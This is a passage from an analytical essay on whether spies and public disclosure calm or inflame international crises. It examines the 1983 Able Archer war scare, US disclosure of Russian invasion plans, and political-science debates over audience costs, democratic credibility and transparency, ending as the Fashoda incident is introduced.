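In 2026 a CIA director again travelled to Moscow, this time to warn Russia not to attack NATO, according to The Wall Street Journal's *CIA Chief’s Surprise Moscow Trip Was to Warn Russia Not to Attack*. That warning had much stronger backing than the earlier one, because the United States has promised by treaty to defend NATO's members.

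### Did disclosure delay the attack or change it?

Jones concludes that the disclosures delayed the invasion and gave the West time to prepare, but his evidence is thin. Blinken was convinced that Putin would have attacked sooner if the United States had not publicly exposed his plans, but Blinken had helped run the campaign. Jones also relies on the American air force theorist John Boyd, who argued that doubt and mistrust slow an enemy's decisions. Boyd's argument gives a reason to expect a delay but cannot show that one happened.

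The predicted invasion date slipped. In mid-November the Americans and British thought Russia would be ready in about two months. Later estimates pointed to 20 January and then to 16 February. But the invasion came in early 2022, as the December leak had forecast, and factors other than disclosure could explain the timing. Russia was still adding troops in mid-February. Western officials also told reporters that China had asked Russia not to attack before the Beijing Winter Olympics ended, and the invasion began four days after the closing ceremony. Riemer thinks disclosure gave Ukraine more time but acknowledges that it may have hastened the attack.

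Exposure more plausibly changed how Russia prepared. American intercepts reportedly showed Russian officers upset that their plans had leaked, and Riemer suggests that the resulting distrust harmed communication within the Russian forces. Many units arrived at the border without knowing that they were about to fight. But Putin had hidden the plan from most of his officials from the start, so this confusion might have occurred even if the United States had published nothing. To confirm that exposure had an effect, historians would need Russian records showing that someone moved the date of the invasion or dropped an operation because of the American disclosures.

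## Did spies calm the superpowers in 1983?

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. NATO was not planning to attack, but the Soviet Union may have feared that it was. Some historians think the two sides came close to an accidental nuclear war, while others think Moscow was never seriously worried.

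Two spies sent messages that could have calmed one side or the other. Rainer Rupp, who worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels, told East Germany that NATO was not preparing to attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, told the British that Moscow was afraid. A spy's report should be more believable than a government's reassurances, because the spy sees papers the other side was never meant to read.

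### A rehearsal for nuclear war

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) describes the 1983 script, in which Soviet troops invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then cross into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responds with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe and, when those fail to stop the advance, with an all-out attack.

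According to a British summary from March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier exercises its forces had started at general alert, but in 1983 messages moved them there on paper from normal readiness, one stage at a time. Anyone listening in would have heard something closer to real preparations for war. To show that the exercise was only a rehearsal, the White House kept President Reagan, the vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it.

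The exercise came at a bad time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. New American Pershing II missiles, which Soviet officials feared could hit Moscow within minutes, were about to arrive in West Germany. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill and had not appeared in public since August.

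### The search for signs of an attack

In 1981 the KGB began a project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, called RYaN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office a standing order to look for such preparations, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), an investigation by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Headquarters assumed that NATO would strike seven to ten days after a preliminary decision, and it wanted a report every two weeks, even if the office had found nothing. The KGB's signs of war included full car parks at the White House, big blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums packing away their treasures.

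The Board thought RYaN had made Soviet fears worse. KGB officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming reports because Moscow kept asking for them. In 1941, Stalin's intelligence chief had similarly given him the reports he wanted.

Miles replies that in 1983 RYaN was still a research project. Its main purpose was to build a computer system that could weigh many signs at once, and the KGB housed it in a research institute. The intelligence services did not settle the list of 292 signs until 1986. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, likewise describes the KGB and its East German partner as trying to develop a warning system between 1981 and 1989.

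Miles and the Board mostly describe different parts of RYaN. Miles shows convincingly that no computer was pushing Moscow towards war in 1983. But KGB officers abroad were already collecting reports by hand, and headquarters was reading them. Their orders show that Moscow took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously, though any Soviet intelligence service might have done so after the German invasion of 1941.

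### What Rupp told East Berlin

Rupp joined NATO's staff in 1977 and photographed about 10,000 pages of secret documents for East Germany. In an interview for The Berliner's *Cooling the Cold War*, he said he had reported during Able Archer that, as far as he could see, NATO was not planning an attack. He sent coded messages by phone to East Berlin, using a device that looked like a pocket calculator to turn them into a short burst of static. He would not claim to have prevented a war, and said only that other people had made that claim about him.

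The evidence for this message comes from recollections published after the Cold War. Rupp has said his handlers contacted him on 9 November. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended that day, which would have left almost no time for his answer to matter. The Board puts the end of the alert at 11 November, which leaves more time, but the exercise also finished that day, so the alert would probably have ended anyway.

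How much Rupp could have reassured Moscow depends on how likely he was to notice a real attack. Suppose Soviet leaders saw a 10 per cent chance that the exercise was cover for one. If Rupp would have spotted nine in ten such plots, his report would have lowered that chance to about 1 per cent. If he would have spotted only half, it would have remained above 5 per cent. The United States could have hidden a surprise attack from most of its allies, so a suspicious reader in Moscow might have assumed that Rupp would spot only half.

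There is better evidence for what East Germany learned before the exercise. In September 1983 its defence minister told its leader, Erich Honecker, that Able Archer would go much as it had in earlier years. An East German military report described the script in detail and said the nuclear strikes in it were there for the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. Miles credits Rupp with helping to inform such reports. After the Cold War, a Soviet general said that his side had listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed it would recognise a real order. If Soviet officers were calm, routine spying like this was probably part of the reason.

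But stolen documents did not always reassure the people who read them. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* reports that East German spies obtained NATO's actual war plans, which were essentially defensive, but that East German and Soviet leaders believed the plans were meant to hide preparations for a first strike.

### What Gordievsky told London

Gordievsky passed genuine KGB orders about RYaN to the British and later published a collection of them. None of the published documents links RYaN to Able Archer. His evidence for that link was his memory of an urgent telegram, which he said arrived on 8 or 9 November and reported an alert at American bases. Miles notes that no copy has been found and that KGB officers then in Washington did not recall such a telegram. The Board accepted that Moscow had sent one, but probably relied at least partly on Gordievsky, since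 it describes how the KGB's London office interpreted the message.

Gordievsky's warnings were slow to reach American officials. In March 1984 British intelligence sent Washington a report on Soviet fears, which the American agencies did not receive well. When the British ambassador raised the subject at the State Department, the official who prepared the department's response gave a sceptical account meant to "discourage the British". Gordievsky fled to Britain in July 1985. His fuller report reached a small group of American officials that October, almost two years after the exercise.

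Gordievsky was also a more cautious witness than many accounts suggest. When the British debriefed him in 1985, he said he had never believed in the threat and suspected that RYaN was partly a manoeuvre in Kremlin politics. He knew nothing about the Soviet military alert. He knew what Moscow had asked its officers to look for, but had no direct knowledge of what the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, believed.

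American officials doubted the Soviet fear mainly because Moscow had an obvious reason to fake it, since frightened voters in Western Europe might have stopped the new missiles. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, wondered why, if the fears were real, the Soviets had not raised them through diplomats. Andropov had raised a similar fear in June 1983, though it was of accidental war rather than a planned American attack. *The 1983 War Scare* (Nate Jones, 2013) reports that he warned an American envoy, Averell Harriman, four times about war through miscalculation.

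In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a list of Soviet measures that seemed too expensive to be just for show, such as keeping army trucks back from the harvest and delaying troop rotation. Fearon's argument about costly signals supports Casey's reasoning. Still, the costs show only that Moscow was serious about readiness, not that it expected an attack that year.

### The case that the danger was real

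The most striking evidence is a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise. He wrote it in January 1989, as he retired from running the Defense Intelligence Agency. State Department historians later printed his account in an *Editorial Note*.

On 5 November 1983 Perroots read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes, which could have meant at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts guessed it was loading weapons it had never carried. His commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots thought the evidence was too weak and advised waiting.

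A second report arrived on 2 December, after the exercise had ended. It said that the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet air units had secretly stopped flying, and the Americans took about a week to notice. Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known all this in time.

Perroots got it right partly because he knew so little. The CIA's reply to him acknowledged that another officer, even with better intelligence, might recommend a precautionary alert and set off an escalation. Knowing more about what Soviet forces were doing could therefore have made the crisis worse, unless the Americans also knew why they were doing it. In SpyCast's *Closer than Cuba* (2026), the former Air Force intelligence officer Brian Morra recalls that Perroots held back to avoid feeding Soviet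 paranoia. The memorandum gives a less heroic reason and deserves more trust than a memory more than forty years old.

The Advisory Board took up the question after Perroots complained, reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. Besides the alerts, it found that the Soviets had moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and had flown more than 36 intelligence missions, well above the usual number. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but admitted that it could not easily tell how deeply. It also criticised the two American intelligence estimates of 1984 that had dismissed the scare as propaganda. The estimates had argued that Moscow could not have expected an attack because it had put only a few air units on alert. The Board answered that analysts had no information about the other units and had assumed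 they were not on alert.

The State Department published the Perroots memorandum in a volume of records in 2021. According to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, the volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022 and came back in January 2025 without the 15 pages on Able Archer. Their removal is not evidence that Perroots was right. Courts had meanwhile ruled that the CIA did not have to release the original memorandum. The National Security Archive, a research group that had sued for the memorandum, republished the missing pages with other records in November 2025.

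In another of the records, a Soviet colonel wrote in a confidential military journal in February 1984 that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell apart from real preparations for large-scale aggression. This shows that the worry had reached professional officers, though an officer arguing for vigilance had reason to stress it. The Archive also published a CIA study for the first time. The study leaves open how far the scare reflected real fear and how far Soviet officials had created or used it for their own ends.

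### The case that nobody panicked

Miles argues that most accounts of a near-war depend on Gordievsky and on American documents, which cannot show what Soviet leaders thought. He therefore searched the archives of Soviet allies. A Czechoslovak intelligence report gives Able Archer barely more than a page. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic matters, and its records mention no attack. Soviet doctrine required the Politburo to be involved in any pre-emptive strike. Andropov could have decided something from his sickbed, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits.

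Several Soviet generals and officials later denied that there had been a scare, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then in the Politburo, said the exercise never came up. As Nate Jones points out, Soviet analysts knew the whole series of manoeuvres as Autumn Forge, so someone who did not remember "Able Archer" may not have recognised the name. Marshal Akhromeev, a senior officer on the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer but called Autumn Forge one of the most dangerous exercises. General Danilevich's denial is stronger evidence, because he recalled great tension in 1983 and still insisted that nobody had expected an immediate attack.

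Miles also emphasizes that, by his account, the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise was turning to nuclear weapons. He argues that frightened commanders would hardly have relaxed then. This would be strong evidence if the date were certain, but the Board reported that the Soviets were still grounding aircraft until 10 November.

Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, responds directly to Perroots. He says that an alert during a large NATO exercise is normal, and that Perroots changed his mind years later because of Gordievsky's story, not new information about Soviet forces. The memorandum contradicts the second point. Perroots learned about the 4th Air Army in December 1983 and says he spent the next six months warning colleagues about it, well before he read Gordievsky's reports. Miles's article does not discuss the December message, which is the hardest part of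 the case to dismiss.

The two sides' evidence conflicts less than their rhetoric. Miles is probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week and never considered striking first. Perroots and the Board are probably also right that some air units took unusual and partly secret nuclear precautions. Commanders can prepare for an attack they think very unlikely, especially during a rival's exercise and just before a national holiday. The KGB's archives and much of the Soviet military record remain closed, so new documents could change this assessment.

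### Did the warnings change Reagan?

On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody intended to attack. He and his secretary of state had been discussing a small group of experts who could help set up channels to Moscow. In January 1984 he gave a notably more conciliatory speech.

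McFarlane remembered Reagan's views differently. In December 1988 he told an interviewer that he had discussed Gordievsky's reporting with Reagan several times in 1983 and 1984. He said Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which the United States could not let bother it, or pretending to be afraid, which was even more reason to ignore them. By McFarlane's account, Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second.

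The National Security Archive says the diary contradicts McFarlane, and on one point it does, since Reagan plainly wanted to reassure the Soviets rather than ignore them. The diary is also better evidence of his mood, because it is a private note made at the time. But it mentions neither Able Archer nor Gordievsky, and it does not rule out McFarlane's claim that Reagan had planned the policy change long before. Reagan also had other reasons to think about nuclear war. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about the destruction of a Kansas town, and wrote that it left him greatly depressed.

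Reagan had not made up his mind either. In March 1984 the notes for his meeting with the American ambassador to Moscow included the question of whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or were just "huffing and puffing". Three months later, according to McFarlane, Reagan called Casey's list of Soviet preparations "really scary". He seems to have sometimes believed that the Soviet leaders were afraid and sometimes doubted it. Gordievsky may have strengthened an inclination Reagan already had, but the British report of March 1984 came too late to have influenced the January speech.

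### What the spies could have achieved

If Miles is right, nobody in Moscow was about to act, so Rupp did not avert an attack. His message confirmed what Soviet and East German officers already believed. His earlier reports may still have helped them recognise that NATO was only holding an exercise, though they had also watched it hold similar ones every year.

If the Board is right, Rupp's message could have mattered, but no document shows that a Soviet commander received it and changed an order because of it. Perroots lacked Gordievsky's information, which did not reach him until 1985. An officer who knew that Moscow feared an attack during an exercise could have read the Soviet alert as defensive and seen the danger of matching it. The information's practical value was for later exercises, and by the spring of 1984 some American officials wanted to warn the Soviets before holding them.

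Gordievsky may have influenced Western policy even if the fear he described was exaggerated. Torigian (2021) suggests in *Article Review 1024* that Able Archer's greatest importance may be what Reagan came to believe about it, whether or not he was right. Miles thinks Soviet leaders largely manufactured the wider scare to turn people against the new missiles. On that view, Gordievsky unknowingly passed on some of their propaganda, and his secret reports made it more believable than any speech could have. The West deployed the missiles anyway, so believing him did it little harm.

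## Are the threats of open societies more credible?

Western governments needed a spy like Gordievsky to learn what Moscow feared, but anyone can learn a good deal about a democracy from its newspapers. Its leaders make threats on television, their opponents criticize those threats in parliament, and pollsters publish how many voters want a war. Many political scientists think this openness makes a democracy's threats easier to believe. If it does, rivals should be less likely to mistake a real threat for a bluff and end up at war as a result.

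### The price of backing down

A threat should persuade nobody if the leader making it risks nothing by doing so. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argues that publicity creates this risk. He models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. In the model, the domestic political penalty for backing down, called an audience cost, grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

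This cost can reveal resolve, because a leader who does not want to fight will hesitate to risk it. It can also create resolve, because a leader who has made a public threat may come to prefer war to backing down. Fearon expects democracies to benefit most, since voters can easily remove a leader who embarrasses them. He suggests that clearer signals might even ease the security dilemma between democracies. But if both leaders commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that neither wanted at the start.

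Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, questions why voters would punish a bluff, since bluffing is sometimes sensible, as poker players know. Voters may care about national honour, or may take a failed threat as a sign of incompetence. But Schultz finds it unclear why they should think less of a leader who threatens and then backs down than of one who never dared to threaten.

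Schultz uses a simple game to work out what audience costs would do. Suppose that B holds a prize worth 100, and A can demand it under threat of force. B can concede or resist. If B resists, A must either fight or back down and pay the audience cost. Each side expects a net loss from war of anywhere between 0 and 100, and knows only its own figure. Schultz's formulas then give these results:

| A's audience cost | Chance that A makes a threat | Chance that B resists a threat | Chance of war |
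|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | 80% | 20% |
| 50 | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| 80 | 100% | 25% | 20% |

A higher audience cost always makes B less likely to resist, but it does not always make war less likely. When the cost rises from 25 to 50, more governments would rather fight than back down, and B still resists two-thirds of threats.

But if A's politics are so open that B can see A's expected loss from war, A makes a threat only if it would carry it out, B always concedes, and war never happens. This peace favours A, since B gives up the prize whenever A is willing to fight for it.

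### When the opposition agrees

Schultz argues that democratic threats might be believable because opposition parties want to win the next election. If a war would be unpopular, the opposition gains by speaking against it, which shows foreign governments that the leader's support is weak. If the war would be popular, opposing it is risky, so the opposition tends to back the threat. A leader who knows this will bluff less often, even if voters don't care about broken promises.

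Suppose a foreign government thinks half of a democracy's threats are bluffs, and that the opposition backs 80 per cent of the real ones but only 20 per cent of the bluffs. The chance that a threat is real then rises from 50 to 80 per cent if the opposition backs it, and falls to 20 per cent if the opposition objects.

The signal is weaker if the parties disagree about almost everything. If an opposition backs only 20 per cent of real threats and 5 per cent of bluffs, its support is still informative, but its objections lower the chance that a threat is real only slightly, to 46 per cent. Polarisation may also harm a country's credibility more broadly. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin found in 2026 that polarisation lowers foreigners' trust in the United States, whichever party is in power. Their study concerns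 American reliability, including nuclear guarantees, so it is only indirect evidence about threats.

### Do targets give way to democracies?

An older theory, dating back to Immanuel Kant, holds that democracy constrains leaders. Citizens bear the burden of wars, so a leader who answers to them has more to lose by fighting. If this were democracy's only effect, foreign governments should doubt democratic threats and resist them more often. If democracy mainly gives foreign governments information, they should resist less often. Both theories can predict fewer wars, so Schultz looked instead at how the targets of threats responded.

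Schultz used 1,654 militarized interstate disputes from 1816 to 1980 and kept only the states involved from the first day. He counted a target as resisting if it responded with its own threat, display or use of force. The initiator was a democracy in about a quarter of the cases. He adjusted for military power, shared borders and alliances. He also adjusted for what the initiator wanted, because democracies might make smaller demands.

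Targets were less likely to resist democracies. In a dispute over policy between two neighbouring minor powers that were not allied, an undemocratic target had an estimated 43 per cent chance of resisting an undemocratic initiator and a 34 per cent chance of resisting a democratic one. Making the undemocratic initiator a major power would have reduced the chance by about the same amount. Whether the target was also a democracy made no clear difference, so the result applies to democratic initiators in general, not just to disputes between democracies.

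The finding depends on leaving out 250 disputes from the two world wars. Schultz dropped them after seeing that targets behaved differently in those years. With them included, the estimated effect falls by about half and is no longer statistically significant. He had a fair reason to treat general war as a special case, but a test specified before he looked at the data would have been more convincing.

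Democracies might also choose to threaten states that tend to give in. Schultz checked this by accounting for each target country's general tendency to resist, which reduced the estimated effect of democracy by 30 per cent. The reduction could be due to chance, and this method cannot detect whether democracies wait until a usually stubborn country is weak. Schultz acknowledges that this kind of selection could still explain his result. He also notes that democracy might both constrain governments and inform their opponents, in which case his test shows only that the second effect is stronger.

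### Disputes without threats

A more basic problem is that the dispute data were a poor record of threats. If a patrol boat seizes a foreign trawler and the trawler's government sends no warship, the data may show an unanswered use of force, but that government hasn't given way, because nobody demanded anything of it. A government can also reject a demand without taking military action, so the lack of a military response doesn't show that it gave way.

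*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) found that most disputes in the standard data contain no demand backed by a threat, and that very few contain a successful threat by a democracy. In data on explicit threats, democracies were no more successful than other states.

Schultz had partly anticipated this problem. The initiator wanted no change in about 27 per cent of his cases, and he reports that dropping them did not affect his results. But a state that wants a change may still not have threatened force to get it. Downes and Sechser's comparison is the better test of threats, and it seriously weakens Schultz's evidence. Gibler and Miller had earlier complained that the coding of "reciprocation" can depend on who started a skirmish, which weakens his evidence further.

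Openness may still affect credibility, despite the result of this comparison. A state whose threats are believable may demand more, and so be refused as often as a state that bluffs to win small concessions. Governments may also never have to make the most believable threats, because the other side has already given way.

### Do leaders tie their own hands?

If audience costs matter, the records of crises should show leaders using them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed the crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, and studied the cases that looked most favourable to the theory. They found hardly any evidence for it. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and voters cared more about whether a policy was wise than whether it matched an earlier speech. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public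 that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

Snyder and Borghard's clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956. After President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt. They then gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal, and told Egypt to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but withdrew under American financial pressure. In September, 49 per cent of Britons had disapproved of issuing an ultimatum and 34 per cent had approved. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis. Eden resigned in January 1957. Snyder and Borghard attribute this to his health, although they note that some Conservative hawks may have gently pushed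 him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election.

Suez fits Schultz's account better. The Labour opposition objected as soon as Eden made the threat. According to one of Nasser's advisers, films of a huge anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square led Nasser to drop plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. He learned that Britain was divided, but the opposition had not exposed a pure bluff, because Britain did attack. The United States did more than Labour to stop the war.

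The Cuban missile crisis offers the best evidence that a leader felt an audience cost. On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that they had, he told his advisers he should have said "that we don't care". He and his brother Robert agreed that he would have faced impeachment if he had done nothing. But 70 per cent of Americans already wanted tougher action against Cuba before the missiles were revealed, so Kennedy would have been in trouble even without the warning. His defence secretary also pointed out that the warning had promised action but had not specified what kind. Snyder and Borghard also find no sign that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles because he understood Kennedy's predicament at home.

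President Carter also faced pressure from a hawkish public. By March 1980, 60 per cent of Americans wanted stronger action to free the diplomats held hostage in Tehran. Carter threatened military action in April, and a rescue attempt failed a week later. Voters punished him, but Snyder and Borghard found no complaints that he had broken his word. In 1994, by contrast, Haiti's military rulers gave in to an American threat of invasion that only 31 per cent of Americans supported. The rulers' supporters had gathered at the docks to shout "Mogadishu!", referring to the recent American withdrawal from Somalia after light casualties. American military power seems to have mattered more than public support for the threat.

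The evidence from other cases is mixed. Albert Wolf argues that audience costs helped bring down Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert, who failed to deliver on his threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. But the war was also disappointing, and voters might have blamed Olmert for that whatever he had said beforehand. By contrast, Americans largely approved when President Obama did not enforce his "red line" against chemical weapons in Syria.

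### What if the cost prevents the bluff?

Defenders of audience costs reply that the record would look like this if their theory were true. As Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* explains, leaders are less likely to make an empty threat the more they expect to be punished for it. The leaders who do back down are then mostly those who expected to get away with it, and a historian who studies only them will conclude that backing down does leaders little harm. Vague threats might even support the theory, since leaders have little reason to leave themselves a way out unless backing down from a clear threat would hurt them.

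Snyder and Borghard answer that the theory requires leaders to run a real risk of punishment, and that some do get caught bluffing. Their evidence about the targets of threats is stronger. Even if audience costs deter most bluffs, a government that gives in because of them must have considered the threatening leader's political problems at home. Such reasoning could have appeared in Khrushchev's papers, but apparently it doesn't.

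Researchers have tried to avoid the selection problem with experiments, in which they can assign an empty threat at random. In a survey by Michael Tomz, Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened and backed down than of one who stayed out. A later survey by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that this penalty is much smaller if the president cites new information as the reason for backing down. Real presidents can nearly always find new information to cite, so the penalty they face may be small.

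*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) studied threats from the point of view of the threatened country. In the experiment, 1,404 Americans read that another country objected to a US military base in a neighbouring state. Some read that the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others read that the leader made no threat. The experiment also varied whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship.

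Respondents expected the leader's own people to mind an empty threat. The share who thought the leader's people would approve was 27 percentage points lower after an empty threat in a democracy and 30 points lower in a dictatorship. Before respondents learned that the leader had backed down, the share who expected an attack was 22 points higher after a threat from a democracy and 24 points higher after one from a dictatorship. Neither difference between the two types of government was statistically significant.

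This result supports Fearon's idea that foreigners can recognise an audience cost, but not his expectation that democracies have an advantage. The generals and party bosses who could remove an autocrat may also act as an audience. However, the experiment's respondents were members of the public reading a short story that made the broken threat hard to miss. They may also have expected people to dislike the threat itself, not just the retreat.

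### Letting foreign reporters in

A free press could make threats more credible even if voters never punished leaders for backing down. Foreign officials can learn from it how strong a country's forces are, what its government wants and who disagrees. The press also helps voters and opposition parties hold leaders to their threats. Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and found that voters become aware of foreign policy blunders only where a country has both widespread, effective media and a robust opposition. A leader in a democracy that lacks either can back down with little fear of punishment, so knowing that a country is a democracy may not be enough to judge whether its threats are credible.

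Bell (2013), in *What you don’t know can hurt you*, measured openness more directly, by how much access foreign media had to each state between 1982 and 1999. More open states were less likely to start conflicts. Their leaders were also less likely to respond to trouble at home with diversionary force, which is intended to distract the public or rally support. This may be because rivals who read about a leader's troubles avoid giving that leader an excuse to fight.

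Bell's finding that open states start fewer conflicts fits the idea that openness reveals a government's intentions better than the idea that it holds leaders to their word. In Schultz's game, a state makes more threats when its audience costs are higher and fewer when outsiders can read its politics. At an audience cost of 50, A threatens 83 per cent of the time if B cannot see A's expected loss from war and 50 per cent of the time if B can. Bell's finding also fits Kant's theory, though, since leaders with more to lose from war should start fewer conflicts.

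It is hard to tell whether openness or democracy is responsible. Schultz cites a count for 1950 to 1992 in which countries had both democracy and a free press, or neither, in 86 per cent of the years observed. Any attempt to separate the two effects relies on the other 14 per cent, which come from countries that are unusual almost by definition. Access for foreign reporters may be a more useful measure of openness, because a dictatorship can censor its own newspapers and still admit correspondents from abroad. The most informative comparison would be between states that are equally democratic, or equally undemocratic, but differ in the access they allow.

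Cause and effect may also run the other way. A government that is planning an attack, or fighting a rebellion it wants to hide, has good reason to keep reporters out. It would then look closed and warlike in the data even if admitting reporters would not have changed its plans. Evidence that conflict fell after a country opened up for reasons unrelated to conflict would be more persuasive.

### What democracies still hide

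Democracies can also prepare for war in private. Some are much better at this than others, which the political scientist Michael Colaresi attributes to retrospective oversight, meaning institutions that let a government keep a secret now on the understanding that the public will learn of it later. He found that democracies with such oversight spend more on their armed forces, have more public support for military action and do better in crises. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) examines whether these democracies also conceal more, using data on democracies that mobilised privately.

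If Colaresi is right, the institutions that make a democracy accountable in the long run can make its intentions harder for other states to judge in a crisis. A leader who mobilises in secret gives up the audience cost that a public threat would create, but gains surprise and can withdraw without embarrassment. The opposition cannot confirm or expose a plan it does not know about. In October 1956, a reader of the British press could have learned that the country was divided over using force against Egypt, but not that the government had already arranged with France and Israel to go to war.

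## When has openness made a crisis worse?

The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argue that a crisis can get worse because outsiders see so much of an open country's politics.

*The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), by Finel and Lord, examines seven crises, from the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States to the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969. Finel and Lord chose crises in which they judged that neither side wanted war, and asked whether openness had eased or aggravated each one. Four of the seven ended in war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they found that openness often made the crisis worse, and that in one case a lack of openness seemed to let tensions ease. They could not tell what effect openness had before the First World War.

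Seven crises are too few to support a general rule. Finel and Lord could judge the effect of openness in six of them. If openness were as likely to help as to harm, it would still make matters worse in at least five of six crises about one time in nine, by chance alone.

The choice of crises is fair in one respect, because openness ought to help most when war would be a mistake. But it leaves out aggressors whom openness might have deterred, and quarrels that never became crises because each side could see that the other meant no harm. In an invented example, 100 quarrels between closed states produce 40 crises and 10 wars, while 100 between open states produce 20 crises and 8 wars. Someone who studied only the crises would see that 40 per cent led to war between open states and 25 per cent between closed ones, and would conclude that openness made war more likely, even though it had reduced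 the number of wars from 10 to 8.

The claim that neither side wanted war is also debatable. The United States declared war in 1812 after a vote in Congress, and historians still argue about what Germany wanted in 1914. And a crisis can get worse on the way to a settlement. Lindley found that in the Concert of Europe, the threats that raised the risk of war were also needed to end the crises.

Lord extended the argument in a 2006 book. In *The Perils of Global Transparency*, Lindley (2007) called the book the most pointed attack yet on the faith in openness. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency* answered that the ill effects of too much transparency were "still a rather hypothetical problem". That seems right about the world as a whole, since governments still hide a great deal, but openness may have done harm in particular crises. It can do harm by producing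 noise, delivering accurate bad news, or putting leaders under public pressure that makes it impossible for them to back down.

### Nasser and Israel, 1967

In May 1967 the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. President Nasser moved his army into Sinai, told United Nations peacekeepers to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June and won within six days.

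Israel was much easier to observe than Egypt, and Finel and Lord think this made war more likely. Nasser had so much material that he could "see whatever he wanted", in words quoted by The Wilson Quarterly. Press reports emphasised Israeli leaders' most belligerent statements, which fitted what he already believed about their intentions. Other reports showed that Israelis disagreed about how to respond, so he assumed he could safely drag out the crisis for political gain.

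Selective reporting can make a government's position look like its opposite, even when every story is true. Suppose ministers make 20 conciliatory statements and 10 threats, and newspapers print 80 per cent of the threats but 20 per cent of the conciliatory statements. A foreign reader then sees 8 threats and 4 conciliatory statements, and concludes that the government is mostly hostile.

Too much openness was only part of what went wrong in 1967. The false report that Israel was massing troops near Syria, which started the crisis, came from Moscow through official channels, not from the Israeli press. Nasser's chief of staff flew to Syria and reported no sign of the troops, but Nasser kept his army in Sinai. Egypt's secrecy also contributed, because it left Israel unsure whether that army was there for show. By his own later account, Nasser eventually read Israeli politics correctly, and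 after Moshe Dayan, a hawk, became defence minister on 1 June, Nasser told his commanders to expect an attack within days.

Saddam Hussein made a clearer mistake of this kind before the 1991 Gulf War. Lord, in *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?* (2001), writes that he saw how little support Congress and the public gave President Bush's threat to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and boasted that Americans had no stomach for a costly war. Americans were in fact divided, and the Senate approved the use of force by only 52 votes to 47, but Saddam seems to have wrongly taken this division as proof that the threat was a bluff.

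### Fashoda, 1898

In July 1898 the French officer Jean-Baptiste Marchand occupied Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile in what is now South Sudan, with about 130 soldiers. In September General Kitchener arrived with 1,500 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops to claim the area. According to EBSCO's *Fashoda Incident*, the two men drank whisky and soda together, agreed to fly their flags over different parts of the fort, and waited for orders.

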